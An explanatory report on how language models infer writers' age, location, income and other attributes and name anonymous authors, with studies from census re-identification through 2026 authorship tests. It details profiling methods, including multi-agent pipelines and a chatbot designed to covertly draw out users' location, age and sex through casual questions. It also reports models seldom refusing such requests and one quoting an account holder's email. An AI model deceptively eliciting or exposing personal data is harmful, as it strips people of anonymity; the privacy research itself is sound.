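# Language models inferring personal attributes and deanonymizing authors from text

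## What can be learned about a writer from text, and what used to protect anonymity?

Deanonymization means linking a real identity to text or data whose author or publisher removed or withheld the name. Journalists and scholars did this long before computers could interpret prose. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do parts of the same work because they can infer facts about a writer from ordinary text, many of which the writer never meant to disclose.

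### Three tasks and two kinds of clue

In an invented example, someone posts on a cookery forum from a pseudonymous account called "quietheron". A pseudonymous account has a lasting username with no public tie to a real name. Over two years, quietheron complains about delays on the number 14 tram, mentions getting home late from rewiring a school, recalls a children's television programme and describes cooking a pike caught that morning. A curious reader could try to do three things with these posts.

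Personal attribute inference means estimating a fact about a writer that the text does not state. The tram suggests a city, the rewiring suggests an electrician, and the television programme suggests someone in their forties. These clues do not give the writer's name, but an advertiser, or a scammer looking for a plausible opening line, may want only the profile.

Authorship attribution means identifying the person or account that wrote a text. For example, someone might want to know whether quietheron wrote an unsigned letter about a negligent building contractor that appeared on a local news site. The traditional method is to compare the letter with writing by known authors.

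Account linking means deciding that two accounts belong to the same person, or that an account belongs to a particular named person. For example, quietheron may also post on a health forum under another username, and keep a page under a real name on a site for tradespeople. A linking method compares quietheron's account with a set of profiles, called the candidate pool, and either picks a match or returns none. Linking often uses attributes that have already been inferred from the text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes deanonymization as profiling an anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity.

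All three tasks use clues from content and style. Content is what the writer says about the world, such as the tram line or the job, and anyone can check it against maps, staff directories and other people's posts. Style is how the writer says it, including how often function words such as "of" and "because" occur and where the commas fall. A style clue is useful only when compared with a second text by the same writer, but it can persist when the subject changes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, gave WNYC Studios, a New York radio producer, the example of a person who writes about recipes under a real name and about politics under a pseudonym. Because the topics have nothing in common, a program has to use style to connect the two.

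### How weak clues combine

Few clues identify anyone on their own. Aggregation combines facts that each reveal little into a revealing profile. The anonymity set is the group of people who fit everything known so far about the unknown writer, and each new clue shrinks it.

Suppose the tram line places quietheron in a city of 1,000,000 people, and the posts also reveal the writer's sex, age band, occupation and a hobby.

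| Clue | Share of people who fit | People left | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | – | 1,000,000 | – |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 1.0 |
| Age band | 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 3.3 |
| Occupation | 1 in 500 | 100 | 9.0 |
| Hobby | 1 in 20 | 5 | 4.3 |

One bit of information cuts the set of candidates in half. Singling out one person in a million takes about 19.9 bits, and these four clues supply 17.6. The rare occupation supplies about half of those bits. On average, five people remain, and the true writer is among them only if every clue is right. If the age estimate is off by one band, the remaining set is about the same size but doesn't include quietheron.

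The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the others, but real clues seldom are. Suppose that 98% of the city's 2,000 electricians are men, which makes 1,960 men and 40 women. If quietheron is a man, learning his sex after his occupation adds almost nothing, and about ten people match all the clues instead of five. If quietheron is a woman, her occupation and sex leave 40 people, and the age band and hobby reduce that to an expected 0.2, so she is very probably the only match. Correlation between clues therefore makes typical members of a group harder to identify and atypical members easier to identify.

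A similar calculation applies to linking two pseudonyms. Enough ordinary details can together show that they belong to the same person, even if no single detail does. The blogger dynomight works through an idealized version with 490 million people and clues on which any two strangers agree half the time. With five matching clues, about 15 million people would match by chance. Around 29 clues bring the expected number of chance matches down to one, and with 70 a coincidence is almost impossible.

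### From census tables to writing style

Researchers first measured this effect on tables of data. Using 1990 US census figures, Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and full date of birth. The estimate fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did.

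Sweeney also showed how to find the names of people whose combination of these facts was unique. The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost twenty dollars and included each voter's name, address and the same three facts. Many US states collected hospital records that listed those facts and a diagnosis but no name. Anyone with both tables could join them using the shared facts. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so there were 365,000 possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date over a hundred years, but only 54,805 voters.

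The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap but suspected that coarse age data for ZIP codes in the 1990 census contributed to it. Another of Golle's results matters more for text. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, the unique share drops to 0.2%, and the typical person under 50 shares their birth year, sex and ZIP code with a group of about 200. Forum posts tend to reveal a rough age but hardly ever a birth date, so identifying a writer from them requires more clues, or rarer ones.

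Both studies include real cases of correlated clues. One Chicago ZIP code that Sweeney examined consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65, so an age that would be unremarkable elsewhere narrowed the search to a few people. Young adults are harder to single out in university towns. Golle found that a 19-year-old woman in College Station, Texas, shares her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others.

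In August 2006, the internet company AOL released the text of three months of web searches by some 657,000 Americans, with a number in place of each name. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two *New York Times* reporters used the searches of user 4417749 to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. When a reporter read some of the searches to her, she recognized them as her own. She had also searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder. A reader would naturally have inferred that she was ill, but she had been researching her friends' complaints.

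That October the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 anonymous subscribers, as material for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would have to know about a subscriber to find that subscriber's record. Their method starts from a few films the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates, and gives every record in the dataset a score:

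$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\log n_i}\, \text{closeness}_i(r)$$

The sum runs over the films known to the attacker. Closeness measures how well the rating and date in record *r* agree with what the attacker knows about film *i*, and *n* is the number of subscribers who rated that film. Dividing by the logarithm of *n* gives rare films more weight, because almost everyone has seen the blockbusters and sharing one with the target is weak evidence of a match. A film that 100 subscribers rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 rated.

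The attack then returns a match only if the best score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This test guards against naming the wrong person when the target is absent from the data, which was a real possibility because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked the test by deleting the target's record and running the search again. With high probability, the program correctly returned no match.

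Eight film ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even with two of the ratings completely wrong and the dates off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried public ratings from a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found two strong matches, whose scores were 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate's. They called this a proof of concept because the sample was too small to show how many people the attack could reach, and they could not confirm the two matches independently. For one of the two users, the matched record revealed opinions of political and religious films that the public ratings did not.

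Stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, took its modern form in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used it to settle who had written the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays from the 1780s in defence of the US Constitution. They had a handful of possible authors. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, Narayanan (2012) explains how the same principle applies to larger groups, using the words "since" and "because" as an example. People use the two in different proportions, which typically gives less than one bit of information about the writer, but hundreds of such markers together make a profile.

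Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tried to identify who wrote a short unsigned sample from among 100,000 authors, most of them bloggers. Earlier methods, by Narayanan's account, could tell apart about 300. The 2012 program ranked the right author first in over 20% of cases and among its top 20 guesses in about 35%. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries.

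Letting the program decline to answer when its confidence was low raised its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, from 20% to over 80%. The change also halved its recall, the share of people it could have identified that it identified correctly. Out of 1,000 unsigned samples, it would name the right person for about 100, name the wrong person for about 25, and decline to answer for the rest. A method that misses nine writers in ten can therefore still be dangerous to the writers it identifies and to the people it wrongly names.

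These results came mostly from comparing blogs with blogs. When Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) tested standard stylometry across blogs, Twitter and Reddit, accuracy fell from 83.5% within one kind of site to 34.3% between different kinds. People write differently in a tweet than in an essay. This made it hard to link accounts by style, because the accounts someone would want to link are often on different platforms.

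### Practical obscurity

By 2012, the theoretical outlook for anonymity was bleak, and the data supporting it were public. Yet people kept using ordinary pseudonymous accounts much as before. They were protected by practical obscurity, the protection people have because finding and combining scattered public facts takes too much effort. The Society of American Archivists traces the term to a 1989 US Supreme Court decision about an FBI rap sheet, a compiled record of one person's arrests and convictions. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' access to information and was on the losing side, the Court let the FBI withhold the sheet because its contents, though available elsewhere, were still "practically obscure".

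Obscurity works as a deterrent and comes in degrees. Hartzog and Selinger argued in a piece carried by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) that a determined and well-equipped searcher can always overcome it, but the effort discourages less committed people. Using a pseudonym, staying out of search engines, and writing in hints that only friends will catch all add to that effort.

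The older attacks were hard to carry out. Sweeney's required two tables with columns in common, and the Netflix attack required a table of ratings and some knowledge of which films the target had seen. Quietheron's posts have no columns to match, so somebody would have to read them, notice that the pike and the tram line matter, guess where an electrician who fishes might appear under a real name, and look there. Reporters did that for one AOL user out of 657,000. Lermen and colleagues say pseudonymous accounts went largely unharmed because an attack needed either structured data or skilled investigators, whose time went to high-value targets. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, likewise attribute the past safety of anonymized records to the difficulty of identifying people, and they have since used language models to repeat both the Netflix and the AOL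 identifications.

Language models can lower that cost because they are good at reading unstructured text and picking out what matters. An agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as web search, can also look for more information. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer holds. Their claim is that models do a skilled investigator's work far more cheaply, not that they find more. How widely that conclusion applies depends on how accurate the models are, for which writers, and how often they name the wrong person.

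It also matters how much of the work now fits into one request. Developers of language models can set a per-request limit, a rule for deciding whether a model should answer based on one request and its immediate context. If a user pastes in quietheron's posts and asks for a name, the model has a specific request it can refuse under that rule. If an investigator asks about the tram line on Monday and about fishing clubs on Thursday, each question is harmless on its own. It remains to be settled whether the investigator's long chain of steps has really shrunk to a single request, and what a rule for single requests would have to catch.

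## How well do models infer age, location, income and other attributes from ordinary writing?

A language model given a few dozen posts usually gets the writer's sex and location right. It is less accurate on age and least accurate on income. Published scores range from no better than guessing to above 95%, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers built and scored their tests.

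### The 2023 Reddit test

Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the first comprehensive test in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, using only comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal details, such as those for particular cities.

Two of the researchers read the profiles and labeled the attributes they could infer from a list of eight: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could use a search engine in the hardest cases. Unlike the models, they also saw the name of the forum where each comment appeared. The main test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

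Nine models then received the same comments, one profile per request, and had to give their reasoning and three ranked guesses for each attribute. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time. Smaller models did worse, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%.

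The labelling took 112 hours of work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed all 520 profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20.

### Inference and recall

Earlier privacy research on language models dealt mostly with memorization, in which a model reproduces passages from its training data. Old Reddit comments could easily have been in that data, so Staab and colleagues tested whether models had memorized them. They gave models the first part of each of the 720 comments that were long enough and asked for the rest. The continuations didn't reproduce what the users had written, apart from some web addresses, two well-known jokes and a few other stock passages.

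The model draws on general knowledge to make these inferences. In one of the researchers' examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre. GPT-4 needs to have learned about Melbourne's traffic, but it needn't have seen anything about the commuter. The method therefore works on new comments, and removing someone's posts from the training data would not prevent it.

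Here is an invented comment that gives away rather more:

> Outwith the school holidays the tram's rammed by half seven, so I cycle to site now. Two years out of my apprenticeship and I'm still the one they send up the ladder.

A model's written reasoning might run as follows:

1. "Outwith", meaning "outside", is everyday English in Scotland and rare elsewhere, so the writer is probably Scottish.
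2. Edinburgh is the only Scottish city with trams, so the writer probably lives there.
3. The site, the apprenticeship and the ladder suggest a building trade. Most people in those trades are men, so the writer is probably a man.
4. Apprentices usually start soon after school and train for about four years. Two years later, the writer is probably in his early or mid twenties.
5. A recently qualified tradesman in Scotland probably earns the equivalent of $30,000 to $60,000 a year, which is one of the five income bands in the 2023 test.

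The guess about location rests on two fairly firm facts, although a Scot who had moved to Manchester, which also has trams, could have written the same thing. The guesses about sex, age and income rest on averages, so if the writer is a woman who retrained at 40, the model gets her sex and age wrong. If she works part-time, it probably gets her income wrong too.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example. A post mentions the "Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before the sunset prayer and the price of karak tea, which together point to Doha. The writer also remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games, which suggests an age of about 28 to 33.

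Models have learned many of the averages that such inferences depend on. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about each of 1,000 foreign-born New York residents and asked it to guess another. It guessed income from details such as occupation, district and sex almost as accurately as a statistical model trained on the rest of the census sample.

### Synthetic profiles and teams of agents

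The Reddit dataset contained sensitive facts about real people, so its creators did not release it, and nobody else could repeat the test on the same data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthPAI, a substitute built by some of the same researchers. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 300 fictional people, each with the eight attributes and a writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to hint at the profile without stating it. This produced 7,823 comments, which a person checked and labelled. When 40 volunteers tried to tell the comments from real Reddit comments, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

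GPT-4 inferred 76% of the SynthPAI attributes correctly, the best result among 18 models. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real comments, mainly because real people sometimes state their age or city outright, according to Yukhymenko and colleagues. SynthPAI also supports the view that models infer attributes rather than recall them, since its people are fictional and no model could have memorized facts about them. However, because models wrote the comments, a fictional plumber may post the way a model expects a plumber to post, which would make the plumber easier for another model to recognize.

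*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that uses four cooperating agents instead of a single request. The Strategist decides what to do next, the Retriever collects posts in batches of ten, the Extractor infers attributes from them, and the Summarizer merges the results into a running profile and resolves contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain. With GPT-4, profiling a Twitter user took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, compared with roughly an hour for a person. AutoProfiler has no fixed list of attributes, and on Reddit it inferred an average of 86 per user, including health conditions and family troubles.

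On SynthPAI, AutoProfiler beat the single request for every attribute and every model that Du and colleagues tried. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) did not find this advantage in *GraphProfiler*, where they reran both methods with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The single request scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. They also tested both on real Reddit users with long histories, inferring only age and sex. Among the users whom every method could process, the single request scored 94.8% and AutoProfiler 82.2%. AutoProfiler completed only 144 of the 208 users, while the single request failed on seven whose histories were too long for the model. The two teams used different models and scoring rules, so it isn't clear why their results differ. But for inferring a fixed list of attributes, a single request may do about as well as a team of agents.

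Khan and colleagues built a system that traces each inference back to the posts behind it. For a typical real user, it cited about 3% of the posts. From those posts alone, a model could infer the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A long posting history is risky largely because it is more likely to contain the few posts that reveal the attribute.

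### Strong and weak attributes

The table compares the 2023 Reddit test with later results for GPT-5 on SynthPAI. The second column gives the number of Reddit profiles, out of 520, for which the human labellers could infer the attribute with reasonable certainty.

| Attribute | Reddit profiles with a label | GPT-4, Reddit, one request | GPT-5, SynthPAI, one request | GPT-5, SynthPAI, AutoProfiler |
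|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Location is the most impressive of the high scores because the model had to name the place itself, whereas sex had only two possible answers and relationship status four. If the label was a city, naming only the right country did not count as correct. An age counted as correct if it was within five years.

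Income has the lowest accuracy in every column. The Reddit figure is uncertain, because with only 40 labels the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%. The income bands were wide, with one running from $60,000 to $150,000. Some errors were near misses. GPT-4 tended to guess "low income" before "no income", and its score rose to 87% when Staab and colleagues also counted its second guess.

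The small number of income labels suggests that income is hard to infer from writing. Human readers could estimate it for only one profile in 13, since people seldom mention their pay and the same job can pay very differently depending on hours and employer. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), human judges and models also struggled to infer people's income from the advertisements those people were shown. The best model's age estimates were off by an average of 1.15 brackets, compared with 1.58 for the human judges.

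These models are no longer the best available. Within each model family that Yukhymenko and colleagues tested, larger models scored higher, and newer generations generally did too. Today's models would probably do better on the same tests than the models in the table.

### What the scores leave out

The headline figure of 85.5% covers only the 1,066 facts that the labellers were reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 to be inferred (eight attributes for each of 520 people). Nobody measured how the models did on the rest, where a model that always answers would have been guessing from very little. SynthPAI has a similar gap. Its true answers were known, but it kept only the labels that a human reader had inferred correctly. That removed the cases in which the text misleads a careful reader, where a model is also most likely to be misled.

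The Reddit labels were also inferences. A second labeller went over about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222. The agreement shows that the labels were reasonable, but both labellers could have made the same mistake. The problem is larger for AutoProfiler's Reddit results. Two of its creators checked 1,000 inferences and approved every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, but they had no independent facts about the users. An inference that Thelma Arnold was ill, drawn from her AOL searches about her friends' symptoms, would probably have passed the same check.

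Studies with better labels still find high accuracy for some attributes. Du and colleagues checked inferred profiles of academics and doctoral students on Twitter against their professional web pages, and about 90% of the attributes GPT-5 inferred were correct. Khan and colleagues took labels for long Reddit histories from the users' own "flair", a short tag displayed beside their names, and filtered out comments that directly disclosed the answer. However, they counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age, which favours vague answers. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on inferring only the sex of 1,900 Twitter users from an academic competition, half of them women. It was right 90.2% of the time, while the best specialized program in the competition had scored 82.2% on a comparable set.

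A weak method can look accurate when the categories are broad. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only a username on X, formerly Twitter. They had survey answers from the owners of 1,384 accounts. OpenAI's o3 model got the age band right 90% of the time, and GPT-4o got social class right 88% of the time. But the "adult" band ran from 25 to 64 in a sample with a median age of 33, and "middle class" combined three of the survey's five classes, so a program that answered "adult" and "middle class" for everyone would also have done well.

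The same researchers had created 48 fictional accounts, divided equally among four age bands and three classes so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer. X suspended 21 of them. On the rest, GPT-4o's accuracy was 45% for age and 52% for class, and o3's was 31% and 41%. For political leaning, which had two options, both models were close to 50%. Accuracy stayed high only for sex, at 93%, and the models seem to have inferred it mainly from the name on the account. These accounts were new and had about 30 posts each, which explains some of the drop. On the survey accounts, o3's accuracy for class also depended on how the question was phrased, at 65% with one wording and 18% with another.

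A model that relies too heavily on group averages stereotypes people. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to invent profiles of people from different groups. All four consistently linked certain groups to certain traits in areas such as politics and religion, and the mix of people they produced differed from the real population.

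Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether models can match texts to writers whose style doesn't fit their age. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a few sentences about happiness for a college exam. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the texts to the writers, and random guessing would get a third right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o did about as well as guessing or slightly worse, and usually assigned the teenager's answer to an adult.

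When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, the best model came within three years of the teenager's age, or gave a range that included it, in only a third of attempts. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final lowered its matching score from 94% to 69%. Three of the six models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong, so stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. The test shows that several 2026 models still take formal writing as a sign that the writer is older, but not how common such errors are, because it used only three short texts, chosen because they defy expectations.

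Unusual writers may be easier to single out, but a model is also more likely to get the facts about them wrong.

The models rarely refused to guess. In the 2023 test, refusal rates ranged from zero to 10.7% depending on the developer, and many refusals from the developer with the highest rate involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence. GPT-4o and o3 never refused in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, even when an account was suspended and only a name and picture were visible. GPT-5.6 Sol refused more often than those two models, in 15 of Lee's sessions, sometimes with the explanation that age and gender can't be reliably inferred from an anonymous writing sample.

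### Chatbots and their own users

People also write to the models, often at length and about private matters. ChatGPT can save notes about a user, called memories, for use in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who requested their data under European data protection law and donated it to researchers. ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of them, drawn from 1,058 conversations.

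A chat history could reveal more about a user than the user has stated or the system has saved. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes a test of this with 1,057 people who donated their histories and answered a demographic survey. The researchers used sanitized conversations that a model had already judged to disclose nothing about the user's demographics. The same type of model then predicted attributes, including age bracket and country, from the first 5% of each history, the first 10%, and so on up to the whole.

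A chatbot can also draw out personal information by asking questions. Staab and colleagues built one that posed as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. It told short stories about itself, then asked casual questions designed to narrow down those attributes. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested it on users simulated by GPT-4, which was instructed not to reveal the attributes. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. These rates might differ for real people, who could be more suspicious or more talkative than the simulated users.

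## Can a model name the author of a single text without searching?

A model can often name who wrote a single unsigned text if that person has published a lot. The strongest models of late 2026 can do this without a web search, a list of candidate authors or writing samples for comparison. The evidence suggests that they recognize writers whose work they learned during training, and they almost always fail on people who have published little.

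### Kelsey Piper's tests

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a foreign television series into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked it to guess the author. It named her, and as she recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, it also named her from a student's progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini attributed the column to other writers, though ChatGPT identified her as the author of the film review and the application essay.

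Piper checked whether her account was revealing her identity. She had switched off the chatbot's memory and used its incognito mode, and she got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the programming interface, which bypasses the chat app. These precautions were sensible, because a reader who tried to repeat the test kept getting the names of writers listed in the reader's own saved preferences. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper's name.

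Other writers soon tried the same test on their own work. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* reproduces the journalist Megan McArdle's account of Opus 4.7 naming her from unpublished fiction and a eulogy for her mother. The model needed 1,441 words of a romance novel and 1,132 of a science fiction novel, but only 124 words of the eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the book could have been in the model's training data.

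The most surprising success involved a writer with a small audience. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes writing two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned in public. Opus 4.7 reliably named him. His prompt told the model that it had identified him before, which might have helped, but the model never named him when given that introduction alone.

A commenter on *Claude knows who you are* reported four successes and four failures, and all the successes were on subjects closely tied to the commenter's public profiles. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens found that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never named him when it did guess. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model not to identify people or had released a model that was worse at several things.

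*Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* reports that a model could not identify its author, Mills, who had blogged under a real name for ten years. Mills suggests that the model matches a text to a subculture and then names that subculture's best-known writer. It would then name Piper correctly because she is the best-known writer in hers. One of Piper's own results fits this explanation. When she pasted in messages from a friend who had published little, Claude wrongly named two of the friend's friends, including Piper.

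The successes with unpublished text show that the ability exists, since the model could not have memorized those passages, but they don't show how common it is. Most of the people who reported successes had published a great deal and chose the passages themselves, and a startling success is more likely to be written up than a failure. They also tested mostly their own writing. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for every essay in a certain style would be right about all of hers and wrong about everyone else's.

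### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no tools, web access, candidate list or writing samples. They had to list their observations about the text, state a confidence level and give their best answer even when unsure.

The main risk in such a test is contamination. If a model saw the text with the author's name during training, it can answer from memory. Desai and colleagues therefore used only texts that had never been published under the author's name or were too recent to be in the models' training data.

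The largest set consists of 15,136 peer reviews, the usually anonymous reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They come from 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had helped run the conference, carried out this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Six researchers also contributed 398 reviews they had written for other conferences and workshops.

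The new texts all appeared after September 22, 2026:

- 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals that publish them, including 90 from the *Nature* family
- 120 research papers on language technology
- 206 short stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors
- 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words, for which the models had to give the username.

Desai and colleagues chose September 22, the release date of Claude Opus 5.5, instead of the official end date of the model's training data, because developers often continue training on newer material after that. It is less certain that Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the study, had not seen the texts in training. Its main training data ends in June, but Anthropic released it on November 9, about ten days after the researchers had collected the last text. Still, leaked answers are unlikely to explain its results, since it did best on the two private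 sets.

The researchers also removed bylines, author biographies and reviewers' names, and left out Reddit comments that contained the writer's username. Like Piper, they had to keep the model from using account details. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the model quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text by that person. They ran the main tests through programming interfaces that don't supply such details.

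### Who was named, and how often

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Research papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
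| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Published reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The 2012 stylometry program had writing samples from every candidate and was right about 20% of the time. Fable 5.2 was given no candidates and named the right reviewer for more than half of the ICML reviews. Because the reviews are anonymous, the model presumably connected them to another kind of writing, such as research papers that carry the reviewers' names. Older methods did badly when they had to match writing across genres.

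Some of the scores depend on what Desai and colleagues counted as a correct answer. For a research paper, the model had to name only one of its authors. For the ICML reviews, they accepted small variations in names, and requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55.4% to 50.1%. The score on published reviews is low partly because many of them appear to be written by AI. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged about half, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39% of the rest. For reviews in the *Nature* journals, which tend to recruit prominent experts, its score was 78%.

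The Reddit comments were unusually long and came from 32 forums devoted mainly to science, programming and other specialist subjects, so the score doesn't describe a typical Reddit comment. Fable 5.2's accuracy ranged from 79% on a forum about the programming language C++ to 13% on one about anthropology. The heaviest posters were the easiest to recognize and also supplied more of the comments. Fable 5.2 gave an answer for 860 users and identified 26% of them at least once.

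Identifying a writer's username can matter a great deal even if it doesn't reveal their real name. For example, if someone asks a sensitive question from a second account, a model might recognize their usual account from the wording.

Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on Reddit, although Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model work on a problem for longer, but a separate comparison suggests this made little difference. Fable 5.2 scored 69% at the medium setting and 70% at the high setting on accounts at least slightly familiar to the model.

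DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the table that anyone can download and run, named few authors of any kind. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes a similar weakness in other freely available models, which were ineffective when given only author labels to choose from but improved when also given information about how each author writes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

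Whether the models recognized someone depended heavily on how active that person was on Reddit. Desai and colleagues counted each user's posts and comments in the same forum from June 2025 to May 2026, before Fable 5.2's main training data ends.

| Posts and comments in the forum that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
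| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Fame had a similar effect for fiction. Fable 5.2 named the author of each of the 34 stories by writers whose books had at least 10,000 reader ratings on Goodreads. It named the author of 4% of the stories by writers without a Goodreads profile.

Both patterns would make sense if the models recognize people whose writing they were trained on. The developers don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues couldn't count how much of each person's writing it included. Instead, they gave the model only a name or username and asked how well it knew that person, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very well). They averaged two answers for each person.

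The rating predicted success well. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 40 of the 71 stories by people it rated 1.5 or higher, but the writer of only one of the other 135.

On Reddit, familiarity was a better predictor than activity of whether Opus 5.5 identified an account. In a random pair of one identified and one unidentified account, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. For activity, the figure was 78%. One model's ratings also predicted another model's success, as one would expect if the developers train on much of the same public text.

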